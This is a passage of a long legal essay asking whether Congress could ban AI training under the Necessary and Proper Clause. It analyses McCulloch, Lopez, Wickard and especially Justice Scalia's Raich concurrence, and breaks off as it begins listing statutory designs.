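# Can the Necessary and Proper Clause Support a Federal Ban on AI Training?

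## Why would a federal ban on AI training need the Necessary and Proper Clause?

The Necessary and Proper Clause is the last item in the Constitution's main list of Congress's powers. It allows Congress to pass laws that carry out the federal government's other powers. *Necessary and Proper Clause*, by the law professors Gary Lawson and Neil Siegel, traces the vast majority of federal laws to it, from the statutes that set up government departments to labor law. A nationwide ban on training advanced AI systems would very likely rely on it too. Bills to ban superintelligence are before Congress. One of them, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, defines superintelligence mainly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks.

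Congress must identify a power granted by the Constitution before it can forbid such systems, however dangerous they are, whereas the danger alone could be reason enough for a state legislature to do so.

### Enumerated powers and the police power

The Constitution lists the powers of Congress, called the enumerated powers, and an act of Congress that rests on none of them is invalid. Most are in Article I, section 8, including the powers to tax, to raise an army, and to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The Congressional Research Service's *The Powers of Congress* (2016), a briefing for legislators, identifies the last of these, the commerce power, as the source of many federal criminal laws and some civil rights and environmental statutes.

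States have a general power to legislate for health, safety and morals, which lawyers call the police power. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts gave the examples of punishing street crime, running public schools and zoning land, which states do even though the Constitution's text does not authorize any government to do them. Congress has no such power. As far as this division of authority is concerned, Texas could ban a training run in Texas because its legislators think the result too dangerous to exist. Congress could not do so on that ground alone, because preventing danger, even to everyone alive, is not an enumerated power.

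The Necessary and Proper Clause comes at the end of the list of Congress's powers. It lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper for carrying into Execution" the powers listed before it and every other power that the Constitution vests in the federal government or any of its departments or officers. Opponents of the Constitution thought this gave Congress too much power. Patrick Henry told the Virginia ratifying convention that the clause would let Congress do as it pleased, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Necessary and Proper Clause* recounts. George Nicholas, a supporter, replied that Congress would have gained nothing new if the drafters had followed each power on the list with a power to make laws to carry it out, so adding those words once at the end gave it nothing new either. The legal scholar Randy Barnett (2008) reprints his reply in *The Choice Between Madison and FDR*.

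Nicholas's view is still the law on this point. The clause cannot support a statute by itself. Anyone who defends a training ban under it has to name another federal power and show that the ban helps carry it out.

### The bank case

The leading answer to how much a law must help carry out a federal power comes from a dispute over a national bank. In 1816 Congress established the Second Bank of the United States, partly to rein in the unregulated currency that state banks were issuing, according to DocsTeach's *McCulloch v. Maryland*. Maryland responded in 1818 by taxing banks that it had not chartered. The Constitution does not mention a national bank or a power to create corporations, and Maryland argued that Congress could not call the bank "necessary" unless the government could not function without it.

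The dispute over what "necessary" means goes back at least to 1791, when Congress created the First Bank. Annenberg Classroom's *McCulloch v. Maryland* summarizes how President Washington asked two of his secretaries whether to sign the bill and got opposite answers. Thomas Jefferson thought a law was necessary only if the power behind it would be useless without it. Alexander Hamilton thought it enough that the law be useful or conducive to the end. James Madison, then in Congress, took a middle position, wanting what he later called "some obvious and precise affinity" between the power and the law.

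In *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), a unanimous Supreme Court sided with Hamilton. Chief Justice John Marshall conceded that the clause did not reach everything useful. Some powers, such as making war, levying taxes or regulating commerce, are too great to be implied as means to something else, so Congress has them only if the Constitution grants them expressly. Chartering a corporation was a lesser power, which governments use as a means to other ends. Marshall also held that "necessary" often means only that one thing is "convenient, or useful, or essential to another", a passage that the federal appeals court quotes in *McNutt v. US Department of Justice*, a recent case on home distilling.

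Marshall's test for valid means has governed ever since. If the end is legitimate and "within the scope of the constitution", Congress may use any means that are appropriate and "plainly adapted" to that end, so long as the Constitution does not prohibit them and they "consist with the letter and spirit of the constitution". The phrase "plainly adapted" describes how closely the means must fit the end. It sounds stricter than "useful", and lawyers who want to narrow the clause tend to begin with it.

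The Court has applied the test generously. Modern opinions accept a law if it is a rational means of carrying out a granted power, and Lawson and Siegel note that the Supreme Court has never struck down a federal statute for the stated reason that it was not "necessary". This record is encouraging for anyone defending a training ban, but the Court could still strike the ban down on other grounds.

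Marshall supplied one of them himself. If Congress, "under the pretext of executing its powers", passed laws to accomplish objects that the Constitution had not entrusted to it, the Court would have the painful duty of holding that such an act "was not the law of the land". Barnett shows that Marshall repeated this warning when he defended the decision in the newspapers, under a pseudonym, after a public outcry. Most people who want to ban the training of superintelligence want to prevent a catastrophe, and say so. Few of them care much about the orderly conduct of trade in AI services. If the government defended the ban as a way to regulate that trade, a judge could reasonably wonder whether its object was to regulate trade or to prevent a catastrophe.

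Modern courts do not usually look for mixed motives, and many valid commerce laws have had moral or safety aims. Still, the warning makes it risky to write a ban first and then look for a market it could be said to regulate.

Madison had a different worry, about long chains of inference. In his 1791 speech against the First Bank, he set out the reasoning that the bill required. Congress may borrow money, so it may encourage people to accumulate capital that it can borrow. If it may do that, it may create a bank, and if it may create a bank, it may give the bank a monopoly. If enough such steps were linked, he said, "a chain may be formed that will reach every object of legislation". After decades of government practice he accepted the bank itself, and as president he signed the bill for the second one, but he never accepted Marshall's reasoning. A training ban invites a similar chain. Congress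 may regulate the sale of AI services across state lines, so it may keep dangerous models off that market, so it may stop people from making them, so it may stop a firm from making one that the firm never means to sell. Each step is plausible, but the number of steps is a problem.

### The reach of the commerce power

Every one of those steps starts from the commerce power. The modern outline of that power comes from the Supreme Court's *United States v. Lopez* (1995), which lists three kinds of thing that Congress may regulate under it:

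- the channels of interstate commerce, meaning the routes and networks along which trade moves;
- the instrumentalities of interstate commerce, such as aircraft, together with persons or things in interstate commerce, even where the threat to them comes only from activity inside one state;
- activities that substantially affect interstate commerce.

The case concerned the Gun-Free School Zones Act of 1990, which made it a federal crime to possess a gun near a school. The Court struck it down because carrying a gun near a school is not an economic activity, the ban was not an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity, and prosecutors did not have to connect the particular gun to interstate commerce. The government argued that guns lead to violent crime, which raises insurance costs, discourages travel and disrupts schooling, but five justices thought this reasoning would let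 Congress regulate nearly anything, including marriage and child custody.

The remark about a larger regulation suggests that Congress may sometimes regulate a local activity that would otherwise be beyond its power, because leaving the activity unregulated would undercut a valid regulation of an interstate market. This is the larger-scheme argument. Ten years later the Court relied on similar reasoning in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), where it let Congress forbid homegrown medical marijuana.

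The Necessary and Proper Clause is involved for historical reasons, even though the commerce power already appears to extend to whatever "substantially affects" commerce. For decades the Court treated making things as separate from trading in them. "Commerce succeeds to manufacture, and is not part of it," it declared in 1895, holding that federal antitrust law did not reach a combination that controlled some 98 percent of the country's sugar refining. A training run makes a model and trades nothing, so it would have counted as manufacturing.

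The Court gave up the old approach between 1937 and 1942 without deciding that manufacturing was commerce. Barnett argues that the justices never formally widened the word, and instead let Congress regulate local activities that they admitted were not commerce, on the ground that doing so was necessary and proper to regulating commerce. Barnett argued the losing side of *Raich* and regards this development as a mistake, but the opinions seem to support him on the narrow historical point. In *United States v. Darby* (1941) the Court explained that federal power extends to local activities when regulating them is an "appropriate means to the attainment of a legitimate end", a phrase taken almost directly from *McCulloch*. The majority in *Raich* asked whether the power to make necessary and proper laws for regulating commerce included the power to prohibit local marijuana growing.

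On this account, Congress relies on the clause whenever it regulates local activity that is not itself commerce, whether or not the court's opinion mentions the clause. A ban on AI training would therefore need the clause for whatever part of a training run is local activity of this kind.

### What happens in a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. It starts with a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters, whose initial values are close to random. Software feeds in data, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and the model produces a guess. The software measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the next guess. Large clusters of specialized chips repeat this process an enormous number of times. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told a House subcommittee that a single run can last several months and takes an incredible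 amount of data and computing power (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025).

The training run produces the model's weights, the learned parameters, which are stored as files. Anyone with the files can copy them and send them elsewhere, and can run the model on suitable hardware. A finished model is therefore much easier to move than a wheat crop or a still.

Most real AI projects touch interstate commerce at many points, which makes them poor tests of how far federal power goes. A more useful test is a harder hypothetical case, the "in-house run," in which a firm trains a model covered by the ban on chips it already owns, in a building in one state. The firm uses the model only for its own internal work and doesn't sell access to it, copies of its weights, or products built on it.

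Even in this example, the training depends on earlier commerce. The firm bought its chips, almost certainly from out of state and probably through a supply chain that runs through several countries. Congress can directly regulate or forbid those sales and shipments, but a rule about future purchases would not stop the firm from using the chips it already has.

Much the same is true of cloud computing, where a developer rents time on someone else's machines. The rental is a commercial transaction, often between parties in different states, so Congress can regulate it without the clause. But a developer that trains a model on its own machines rents nothing. Selling access to the finished model or its weights would also be commerce. A ban that covered only models their makers sold across state lines would leave very little to argue about, but it would miss a firm that builds a dangerous model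 and keeps it.

Electricity is a more plausible link between an in-house training run and interstate commerce, because the run needs it and most firms draw it from a grid that crosses state lines. The law firm MBHB suggests something similar in *Constitutional Collision* (2026), noting that people who use an AI model consume internet bandwidth and electricity, which both have interstate markets. This link justifies letting Congress regulate data centers' power supply, but if it also let Congress ban whatever the power is used for, Congress could ban almost anything done in a building with electricity. The school in *Lopez* presumably had electricity too, and the Supreme Court still held that the Commerce Clause did not authorize the federal ban on possessing guns in school zones.

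Apart from the purchases, rentals, grid connection and sales that surround it, AI training is computation done on chips in a building. Nobody buys or sells anything in that step, and nothing has to cross a state line, so the Necessary and Proper Clause would have to supply the power to ban it.

### Ways round the gap

The government would dispute how wide the gap is. Its best reply is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the case of an Ohio farmer who grew about 12 acres more wheat than federal rules allowed and used part of his crop on the farm as animal feed, flour and seed. The Court upheld the penalty. It reasoned that a farmer who grows wheat for his own use buys less of it, and that all such farmers together could move the national price even though one farmer hardly matters. A firm that trains a model for internal use likewise has less need to rent one from another company. A single large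 training run may also use enough chips and power to affect those markets on its own.

This is a good argument, and it makes the case for federal power over an in-house training run stronger than the case for federal power over a gun in a school. Businesses train large models at great expense in the hope of profit, so a court might well call training economic activity and stop there. There are two reasons not to rely on that argument alone. First, if Barnett's history is right, *Wickard* is itself an application of the Necessary and Proper Clause, so the argument already relies on the clause without naming it. Second, the wheat quota controlled supply in order to support prices, so Congress was directly targeting each farmer's effect on the market. A bare ban on training, one that prohibits the computation and regulates nothing else, would have no such aim. Its defenders would have to argue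 that training produces dangerous models, that dangerous models may cause disasters, and that disasters disrupt commerce, which is very similar to the chain of reasoning on which the government lost *Lopez*.

Congress could also make a link to commerce an element of the offense. The *Lopez* majority contrasted the school-zone law with an older statute about felons who receive, possess or transport guns "in commerce or affecting commerce", which required prosecutors to prove a connection in each case. A training ban could apply only to runs on chips that had crossed a state or national border, which would cover the in-house run and practically every other large one. Federal appeals courts have accepted very thin links in gun cases, so the requirement is worth including. It is less clear why a chip's shipment across a border, perhaps years ago, should determine what Congress may forbid its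 owner to compute with it, since almost every household object has crossed one too.

Another claim is that AI development is national by its nature. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), as quoted by the trade publication PYMNTS, calls it "an inherently interstate phenomenon with key foreign policy and national security implications". Frazier told Congress much the same. Both were arguing that states should not regulate it, which does not show that Congress may ban it. Frazier's main reason was that developers cannot afford a separate training run for each state, so one state's rules end up shaping the model everyone else receives. That is persuasive for a model sold to the public, but much less so for an in-house run whose product nobody else receives. Nor can the political branches settle the question by declaring AI development interstate. The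 *Lopez* majority quoted with approval an earlier remark by then-Justice Rehnquist that an activity does not necessarily affect commerce substantially just because Congress concludes that it does.

The claim that AI training is national by nature has a better argument behind it, which rests on the Necessary and Proper Clause. Siegel, writing separately from his co-author, reads the clause in light of a resolution of the 1787 Convention that Congress should be able to legislate where the states are "separately incompetent". States acting alone often cannot solve a problem because each gains by leaving it to the others. A state that banned training by itself might lose the firm's jobs and tax payments to another state and be no safer. Siegel sees solving such problems as close to the reason the federal government exists. Lawson reads the clause as a lawyer would read an agent's instructions.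 A person hired to manage a farm may lease it out but may not sell it, however useful the sale would be. He suggests that regulating commerce within a single state may likewise be too large a power to be implied, so that Congress has it only if the Constitution lists it. If he is right, Congress cannot ban the in-house run, and a good deal of existing federal law also exceeds its power. The cases since 1937 have mostly favored Siegel's reading, but Lawson's has some support among the justices, so a defender of the ban cannot ignore it.

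### Necessary, and proper

A ban on in-house training runs raises two separate questions, and it could satisfy one but not the other. The first is whether the ban is necessary, in Marshall's sense, to something that Congress may do. That depends on what larger regulation the ban is attached to, and on whether that regulation would actually be weakened if private, local training stayed legal. The answer depends partly on facts about chips, weights and how easily a model can leave the developer's premises.

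The second question is whether the ban is proper, meaning consistent with the structure of a government that has only certain powers. For most of American history, hardly anyone thought the word "proper" added much. Daniel Webster told the Court in *McCulloch* that it meant the same as "necessary". That changed in the 1990s, and in *NFIB* five justices treated propriety as a separate requirement, as the Heritage Foundation essay notes. The appeals court in *McNutt* also considered the two words separately when it held the federal ban on home distilling invalid. Evidence that a training ban would work can't answer this question, since a law may be useful precisely because it uses a power that Congress was never given.

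## What did Justice Scalia argue in Gonzales v. Raich?

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the medical marijuana case, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that Congress may forbid a local activity that is not economic and does not itself substantially affect interstate commerce, if allowing it could undercut a regulation of an interstate market. Anyone defending a federal ban on the in-house training run would want to rely on this argument. But Scalia wrote only for himself, and five other justices upheld the same federal law on somewhat different grounds, so lower courts do not have to follow his reasoning.

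### The cases behind the argument

Scalia based his argument on earlier cases. One of the earliest, the *Shreveport Rate Cases* (1914), concerned railroads that charged more to carry freight into Texas from Shreveport, Louisiana, than to carry it similar distances within Texas. Federal regulators ordered the railroads to end the difference, and the Court upheld the order, even though it meant controlling rates for trips within Texas. Scalia summarized the decision as holding that Congress has no authority over a state's internal commerce "as such", but may take all measures "necessary or appropriate" to regulate the interstate market effectively, which may bring some local transactions under its control. He cited a 1937 case about a steel company to support the point that this reasoning extends beyond railroads and other carriers of interstate trade.

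*United States v. Darby* (1941) supported Scalia's argument more strongly. The Fair Labor Standards Act barred employers from shipping goods across state lines if the workers who made them had earned less than a minimum wage or worked too many hours. It also required employers who produced goods for interstate commerce to meet those standards and keep records showing that they had. In *Commandeering the People*, Barnett points out that the Court justified the shipping ban and the rules for employers differently. Shipping lumber to another state is commerce, so Congress could forbid the shipment directly, and the Court refused to examine its motive. Barnett thinks the Court thereby abandoned Marshall's warning about pretext. If he is right, Congress could ban interstate sales of dangerous models and say openly that it wanted to prevent a catastrophe, with little risk that a court would strike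 down the ban for that reason.

Paying a mill worker, however, is not interstate commerce. The Court upheld the wage rules as a means to a legitimate end, citing *McCulloch*, and added that low wages could greatly affect interstate trade. Scalia noted that the Court gave no such additional reason for upholding the record-keeping rule. An employer's records hardly affect lumber prices in other states, but inspectors need them to check whether the employer is obeying the law.

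A year later, in *United States v. Wrightwood Dairy* (1942), the Court let the federal government control the price of some milk sold within a single state, because federal regulation of interstate milk prices would not have worked otherwise. The Court said that where Congress may regulate interstate commerce, it has "every power needed to make that regulation effective".

Railroads, lumber mills and dairies are all businesses, so these cases did not settle whether Congress could use the same reasoning to regulate noneconomic conduct. The main support for the view that it can is one sentence in *Lopez*. Explaining why the ban on guns near schools was invalid, Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that it was not "an essential part of a larger regulation of economic activity", meaning one that "could be undercut" unless Congress also regulated the local activity. The government could not make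 that argument in *Lopez*, and the Court did not uphold any law on that basis. Still, the sentence suggests that a larger regulation can sometimes justify regulating noneconomic conduct, because Rehnquist was writing about gun possession, which the Court had just called noneconomic.

Five years later, in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Court struck down a federal right to sue over gender-motivated violence, again because the conduct was not economic. The Court did not discuss the larger-scheme argument.

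### The marijuana case

Angel Raich and Diane Monson were seriously ill Californians who used marijuana on their doctors' advice, which a 1996 state law allowed. Monson grew her own. Raich could not, so two caregivers gave her locally grown marijuana for free. In August 2002, county deputies and federal drug agents came to Monson's home. The deputies concluded that she was obeying California law, but the federal agents seized and destroyed her six plants. The two women asked the federal courts to stop the government from enforcing the Controlled Substances Act against them. Their lawyers, including Barnett, accepted that the act as a whole was within Congress's commerce power. They argued only that Congress could not use that power against marijuana that nobody had bought or sold and that had never left the state.

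Congress had passed the act in 1970 to create a closed system, in which nobody may make, distribute, dispense or possess a listed drug except as the act allows. The act sorts drugs into five schedules by their medical uses, potential for abuse and effects on the body. Most drugs in Schedules II to V have legitimate medical uses, and the people who handle them must register, keep records, guard their stocks, and follow production quotas and prescription rules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Making, distributing or possessing one is a crime except in approved research. Marijuana was in Schedule I at the time of the case, and the schedule had originally included 80 other substances.

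Congress had also recorded its reasons for covering local activity. It found that nobody could distinguish drugs made and distributed within a state from drugs that had crossed state lines, and that controlling the local activity was essential to controlling the interstate traffic.

The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Kennedy, Souter, Ginsburg and Breyer joined. Scalia agreed only with the result. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote a dissent, most of which Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas joined. Thomas also wrote his own dissent.

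Stevens relied mainly on *Wickard v. Filburn*, the wheat case. He reasoned that people who grow marijuana at home for their own use are producing a commodity with an interstate market, and that together they can affect its supply and demand. The Court needed to find only that Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking so, which roughly means that a reasonable legislator could have believed it. Stevens thought Congress had one because local marijuana is hard to tell from the rest and some of it might leak into the illegal trade. He noted that Raich used about 2.5 ounces a week, but Oakland's rules let her keep up to three pounds, nearly twenty times as much. Exempting home growers could therefore leave "a gaping hole" in the act. He thought *Lopez* was different because the drug law regulated economic activity, and he used a 1966 dictionary's definition of economics: "the production, distribution,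 and consumption of commodities". He added that banning the local possession or manufacture of a product was a common way to regulate trade in it, citing federal laws on eagles, biological weapons, nuclear material, plastic explosives and contraband cigarettes.

### Scalia's reasoning

Scalia began with the three categories listed in *Lopez*, a list he thought was misleading. Trade routes and the goods that travel along them are part of interstate commerce, but an activity that only affects commerce is not. Congress therefore cannot get its power over that activity from the Commerce Clause alone and gets it from the Necessary and Proper Clause. Scalia traced this view to *United States v. Coombs*, an 1838 case about goods stolen from a shipwreck. Barnett reads the history in much the same way, although he and Scalia drew very different conclusions from it.

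Scalia also thought the list was incomplete. If Congress reaches local activity through the Necessary and Proper Clause, the question is whether the law helps Congress regulate interstate commerce, and the activity's effect on commerce is only one reason it might. Congress may regulate a local activity because of its effects when the activity obstructs interstate trade, as when hotels turn away black travelers, or stimulates a trade that Congress wants to restrict. This is the substantial-effects test, and Scalia accepted the limits that *Lopez* and *Morrison* had placed on it. A court may not "pile inference upon inference" to connect a noneconomic activity with commerce.

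But a local activity can also interfere with a regulation without having much effect on commerce, and Scalia applied the larger-scheme argument to such cases. The ledger in *Darby* is an example. An employer who keeps no records of local transactions has little effect on interstate trade, but makes the rules about that trade harder to enforce. Scalia concluded that Congress may regulate "even noneconomic local activity" if that is a necessary part of a more general regulation of interstate commerce, whether or not the activity itself has a substantial effect. The means must be "reasonably adapted" to a legitimate end under the commerce power.

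He admitted that courts had sometimes confused this power with the power over activities that substantially affect commerce, because the two often overlap. In a footnote, he used *Wickard* as an example. On his reading, Congress could penalize the farmer for disrupting its price regulation, not only for affecting the market.

The larger-scheme argument, as Scalia stated it, has requirements of its own. Congress must be regulating an interstate market, because it can use this power only in conjunction with such a regulation. It may also take only those measures that are necessary to make the regulation effective. For noneconomic activity he took the standard from *Lopez*, so that Congress may step in only where its regulation of interstate commerce "could be undercut" if it did not. "Could" is a forgiving word. The government would not have to prove that the regulation was bound to fail, or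 even that it would probably fail. It would still have to identify some way in which the local activity interferes with the regulation, and a general fear of the activity's consequences would not be enough. (Scalia later joined a dissent in *NFIB* that described *Raich* in stricter terms.)

Scalia then applied the rule to the case. Congress was trying to eliminate the interstate market in Schedule I drugs, which it may do because the power to regulate commerce includes the power to prohibit it. The Court had held this since a 1903 case about lottery tickets. Scalia thought it didn't matter that simple possession of a drug is not an economic activity.

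Scalia gave two practical reasons why an exemption for homegrown marijuana could undercut the federal ban. First, marijuana is fungible, meaning that one batch is as good as another, so nobody can tell homegrown marijuana from smuggled marijuana. Second, growers can easily divert it. Marijuana grown at home is "never more than an instant from the interstate market", whatever the grower intends.

Fungibility and diversion are separate problems, though marijuana has both. Fungibility makes an exemption hard to police, while diversion turns the exempt growers into a source of supply. A rifle with a serial number, for example, is easy to resell but also fairly easy to trace. In *Limiting Raich* (2005), written soon after he lost the case, Barnett suggested that a future court could confine the decision to fungible goods. Scalia did not restrict his rule in this way, but he relied so heavily on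 fungibility in applying it that a judge who wanted to limit the decision would have some basis for doing so.

Scalia also kept the other limits in Marshall's test. He wrote that Marshall's phrases "are not merely hortatory" and gave as examples *New York v. United States* and *Printz v. United States*, two decisions from the 1990s in which the Court held that Congress may not order state governments to carry out federal programs. A law that does this is not proper, however useful. Barnett emphasizes this point in *Understanding Justice Scalia's Concurring Opinion in Raich*, a blog post from the later litigation over health insurance. Since Scalia based both the substantial-effects test and the larger-scheme argument on the word "necessary", a law that satisfies either one must still be proper.

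The law professor Douglas Kmiec (2005), in *Gonzales v. Raich: Wickard v. Filburn Displaced*, thought that Scalia had quoted *McCulloch*'s conditions without applying them rigorously. That seems a fair description of what Scalia did in *Raich*. Scalia answered the state sovereignty objection in one paragraph, mostly by saying that it amounted to a claim that the ban was not necessary enough.

### How Scalia differed from the majority

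The majority also used the larger-scheme argument. Stevens quoted the sentence from *Lopez* and concluded that the ban on homegrown medical marijuana was an essential part of the federal scheme. But he also made two findings that Scalia's version of the argument doesn't need. He held that the act regulated economic activity, and that Congress could rationally believe that home growers as a group substantially affected the national market.

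Scalia's larger-scheme argument therefore covers noneconomic activities that Stevens never clearly addressed. But it applies only when Congress is regulating an interstate market. By contrast, Scalia agreed with the majority that Congress needs no larger scheme to regulate economic activity that substantially affects interstate commerce.

The government's case for banning the in-house run depends heavily on whether training a model counts as economic activity. If it does, the government can cite the majority opinion and may hardly need Scalia's concurrence. But a court might decide that computation a firm does for itself is not economic, or that a model nobody sells is not a commodity under the dictionary definition Stevens used. The government would then need Scalia's version of the larger-scheme argument.

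It is unclear how much of that form is law. In *Limiting Raich*, Barnett wrote that the majority had accepted the larger-scheme argument and relied principally on it. In December 2010, in *The Doctrinal Limits of "Necessary" in the Necessary & Proper Clause*, he called it a doctrine that the Court had not yet used to decide a case. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the later one makes sense if Barnett meant only noneconomic activity, because the majority considered growing marijuana economic and so never had to uphold a ban on anything else. This is the safer reading of *Raich*. A lower court that upheld a ban on noneconomic training would be following Scalia's reasoning and some favorable language in the majority opinion, but not a direct holding.

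### O'Connor's objection

O'Connor thought that the decision gave Congress "a perverse incentive to legislate broadly", because a prohibition that is invalid in a short criminal statute, like the one in *Lopez*, becomes valid when Congress puts it inside a large enough scheme. If that was the law, she wrote, *Lopez* was nothing more than "a drafting guide". On that reading, Congress should have made it a crime to transfer or possess a gun anywhere in the country, which would have covered school zones.

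She also applied Scalia's reasoning to the facts of *Lopez*. Guns near schools are never more than an instant from the interstate gun market, which Congress already regulated, in part by barring licensed dealers from selling guns to minors. By Scalia's reasoning, she suggested, Congress could have kept guns away from schools to make that rule effective.

O'Connor called the distinction between a freestanding ban and one inside a larger scheme superficial, but Scalia thought this was how the Necessary and Proper Clause was meant to work, since it allows Congress to support its other powers with laws it could not pass on their own. He also denied that just any scheme could justify a ban. He found it hard to imagine a sensible regulation of the interstate gun market that required a ban on guns within 1,000 feet of schools and nowhere else, and he wrote that the relationship between licensing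 gun dealers and the school-zone ban "approaches the nonexistent".

This is a good reply to part of the objection. Under Scalia's rule, Congress cannot make an isolated prohibition constitutional by attaching it to a statute on a loosely related subject. But a nationwide ban on transferring or possessing guns would probably pass his test, leaving the Second Amendment aside, and it would intrude on the states much more than the law the Court struck down. Scalia did not really dispute this. In his view, Congress is restrained because it has to regulate the whole market to get the power, and people who would welcome a gun ban near schools might not accept that. Stevens likewise mentioned the political checks on broad legislation.

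O'Connor's complaint would apply to AI as well. Members of Congress who cared only about dangerous training runs might prefer to ban those runs and leave the rest of the industry alone. Scalia's argument would not support a standalone ban, so they would have a stronger constitutional case if they regulated the AI market more extensively than they wanted to.

O'Connor also wanted evidence that medical marijuana use affected the national drug market. In *Wickard*, the parties had agreed on a summary of the wheat industry showing that consumption on farms could change the amount of wheat going to market by as much as 20 percent. In *Raich*, the government cited an estimate of more than 100,000 medical users in California but did not explain how their use affected the national market. In Alaska, Hawaii and Oregon, registered patients made up less than 0.05 percent of the population. Congress's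 findings about drugs in general did not mention marijuana, and O'Connor regarded them as little more than an insistence that the ban be absolute. She pointed out that the Court had struck down the law in *Morrison* even though Congress had assembled far more detailed findings to support it.

Stevens replied that the Court had never required particularized findings for each activity a comprehensive statute covers. Scalia said little about evidence. He asked whether Congress "could reasonably conclude" that an exemption would undercut its regulation, and was satisfied with the general points about fungibility and diversion.

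Lawyers disagree about how much deference that implies. Barnett believes that his clients lost Scalia's vote because Scalia applied ordinary rational-basis review. The Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that litigates for limits on government power, argues that Scalia took no position and seems to have applied something stricter. The words "could reasonably conclude" favor Barnett. But Scalia's footnote about guns near schools shows that he was prepared to look at a scheme and decide for himself whether the local ban had anything to do with it. He probably would have deferred to Congress about facts, such as how much marijuana would leak, while expecting the government to describe a connection that made sense.

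### Thomas's reading of "necessary"

Thomas agreed with Scalia that the Necessary and Proper Clause was the relevant provision, but disagreed about how closely a law must be connected to regulating interstate commerce. For Thomas, a law is plainly adapted to that end only if there is an "obvious, simple, and direct relation" between the two. He cited an 1870 case in which the Court rejected a federal ban on selling certain lighting oils within a state because the ban was not a plainly adapted means of collecting taxes.

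Even by this standard, Thomas allowed that a ban on all local growing of marijuana might be valid, since unregulated growers and users could enlarge the interstate market and make it harder to control. He objected to applying the ban to medical users, whom he considered a distinct group. California required patients to have a qualifying illness and a doctor's recommendation, and it issued identification cards that police could check. Doctors already prescribed morphine and amphetamines, and nobody argued that this undermined federal drug law. Even if some medical marijuana reached the illegal market, he thought it would hardly matter in a market worth billions of dollars. It is also disputed whether courts may exempt such a group from a valid statute.

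Scalia replied that Congress did not have to "accept on faith" that California would keep the medical and recreational markets apart. He quoted a passage from *McCulloch* in which Marshall warned against making Congress depend on means that another government "may furnish or withhold". If California relaxed its controls or enforced them badly, the federal ban would be less effective and Congress could do nothing about it.

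That argument is persuasive when the safeguards are a state's. How Scalia would have applied it to a group that federal officials could easily identify and monitor themselves is less clear. Thomas's example of morphine is similar, because federal law allows its use under a system of registration and prescriptions, but Scalia did not discuss it. He could have answered that Congress may use different controls for different drugs, but that would have left open how a court should decide whether a complete ban is necessary or supervision is enough.

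Thomas also argued that the ban was not proper, even if it was necessary. If Congress could regulate six plants grown for personal use, he wrote, its powers had no meaningful limits. Scalia thought a law was not improper just because it regulated something states usually regulate, since Congress may override state policy whenever it validly uses the commerce power. Barnett later called Thomas's approach Madisonian and Scalia's Rooseveltian, saying that Scalia left the fit between means and ends entirely to Congress. "Rooseveltian" describes Scalia's treatment of marijuana better than it describes his footnote about guns near schools.

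### Barnett and Kerr on what the clause adds

If the substantial-effects test already applies the Necessary and Proper Clause, the government may gain nothing by invoking the clause again after failing that test. Barnett and another law professor, Orin Kerr, argued about this in December 2010, just after a federal judge, Henry Hudson, struck down the Affordable Care Act's requirement that most people buy health insurance. Hudson reasoned that not buying insurance was not the kind of economic activity that Congress could regulate under the Commerce Clause, and that for the same reason the Necessary and Proper Clause could not support the requirement.

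As Mazzone (2010) reported in *Virginia v. Sebelius*, Kerr and the law professor Andrew Koppelman objected that Hudson's reading left the Necessary and Proper Clause with no effect. Since *McCulloch*, Congress had been able to choose means that its other powers do not cover by themselves. In *A Quick Reply to Jonathan on the Virginia Mandate Decision* (2010), Kerr supported his view with a passage from *United States v. Comstock*, decided earlier that year.

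Barnett replied that Kerr risked counting the same power twice. Relying on Scalia's concurrence, he argued that *Lopez* and *Morrison* were already limiting what counts as "necessary" when they confined the substantial-effects test to economic activity. A government that failed the test therefore could not avoid the limit by citing the Necessary and Proper Clause separately.

In *Thoughts on Justice Scalia's Wonderful Concurrence in Gonzales v. Raich*, Kerr responded that he loved the theory and hoped the Court would adopt it. But it was one justice's view, and lower courts had to apply the law as it stood. Barnett himself had described his conclusion as "not widely recognized".

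Kerr gave Barnett too little credit on the origin of the substantial-effects test. O'Connor's dissent also derives Congress's power over activities that substantially affect interstate commerce from the Commerce Clause and the Necessary and Proper Clause together, and cites Scalia in support. Rehnquist and Thomas joined that part. Four of the nine justices in *Raich* therefore accepted this account, and the majority's framing of the case was consistent with it. Kerr had a stronger case about the rest of Scalia's concurrence, which no other justice joined.

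Scalia wrote separately largely because he thought the Necessary and Proper Clause lets Congress reach local activity that fails the substantial-effects test but could undercut a larger regulation. Barnett recognized this, so his account does not show that the clause adds nothing. He predicted that the Court would eventually accept the larger-scheme argument in a case about noneconomic activity, though he expected it to find some limit. He proposed that Congress should be able to regulate what people do but not force them to act. A ban on training would easily satisfy that limit because it forbids an activity rather than requiring one. But if training is not economic activity, Barnett's account implies that the government could not defend a standalone ban by listing training's effects on commerce and invoking the clause. It would need a larger regulation for the ban to support.

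### What a training ban would have to satisfy

Under the larger-scheme argument as Scalia stated it, the government would not have to show that training is an economic activity, or that private training runs substantially affect interstate commerce. It would have to meet the following conditions:

1. Congress is using the commerce power to regulate an interstate market. It may do so by prohibiting the trade altogether.
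2. The training ban works in conjunction with that regulation and helps to make it effective.
3. Congress could reasonably conclude that the regulation would be undercut if local, private training stayed legal. In *Raich* the reasons were that nobody could tell exempt marijuana from the rest and that growers could easily divert it.
4. The ban is reasonably adapted to protecting the regulation, so that there is an intelligible connection between the training it forbids and the market that Congress is regulating.
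5. The ban is proper. It violates no other part of the Constitution, and it respects the constitutional structure, including the rule that Congress may not order state governments to carry out federal programs.

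## What larger regulation could a training ban be part of?

Under Scalia's rule, Congress may ban a noneconomic local activity only to support a regulation of an interstate market, so whoever drafts a training ban has to decide what else goes into the statute. There are roughly three designs:

- A bare ban forbids training and regulates nothing else.
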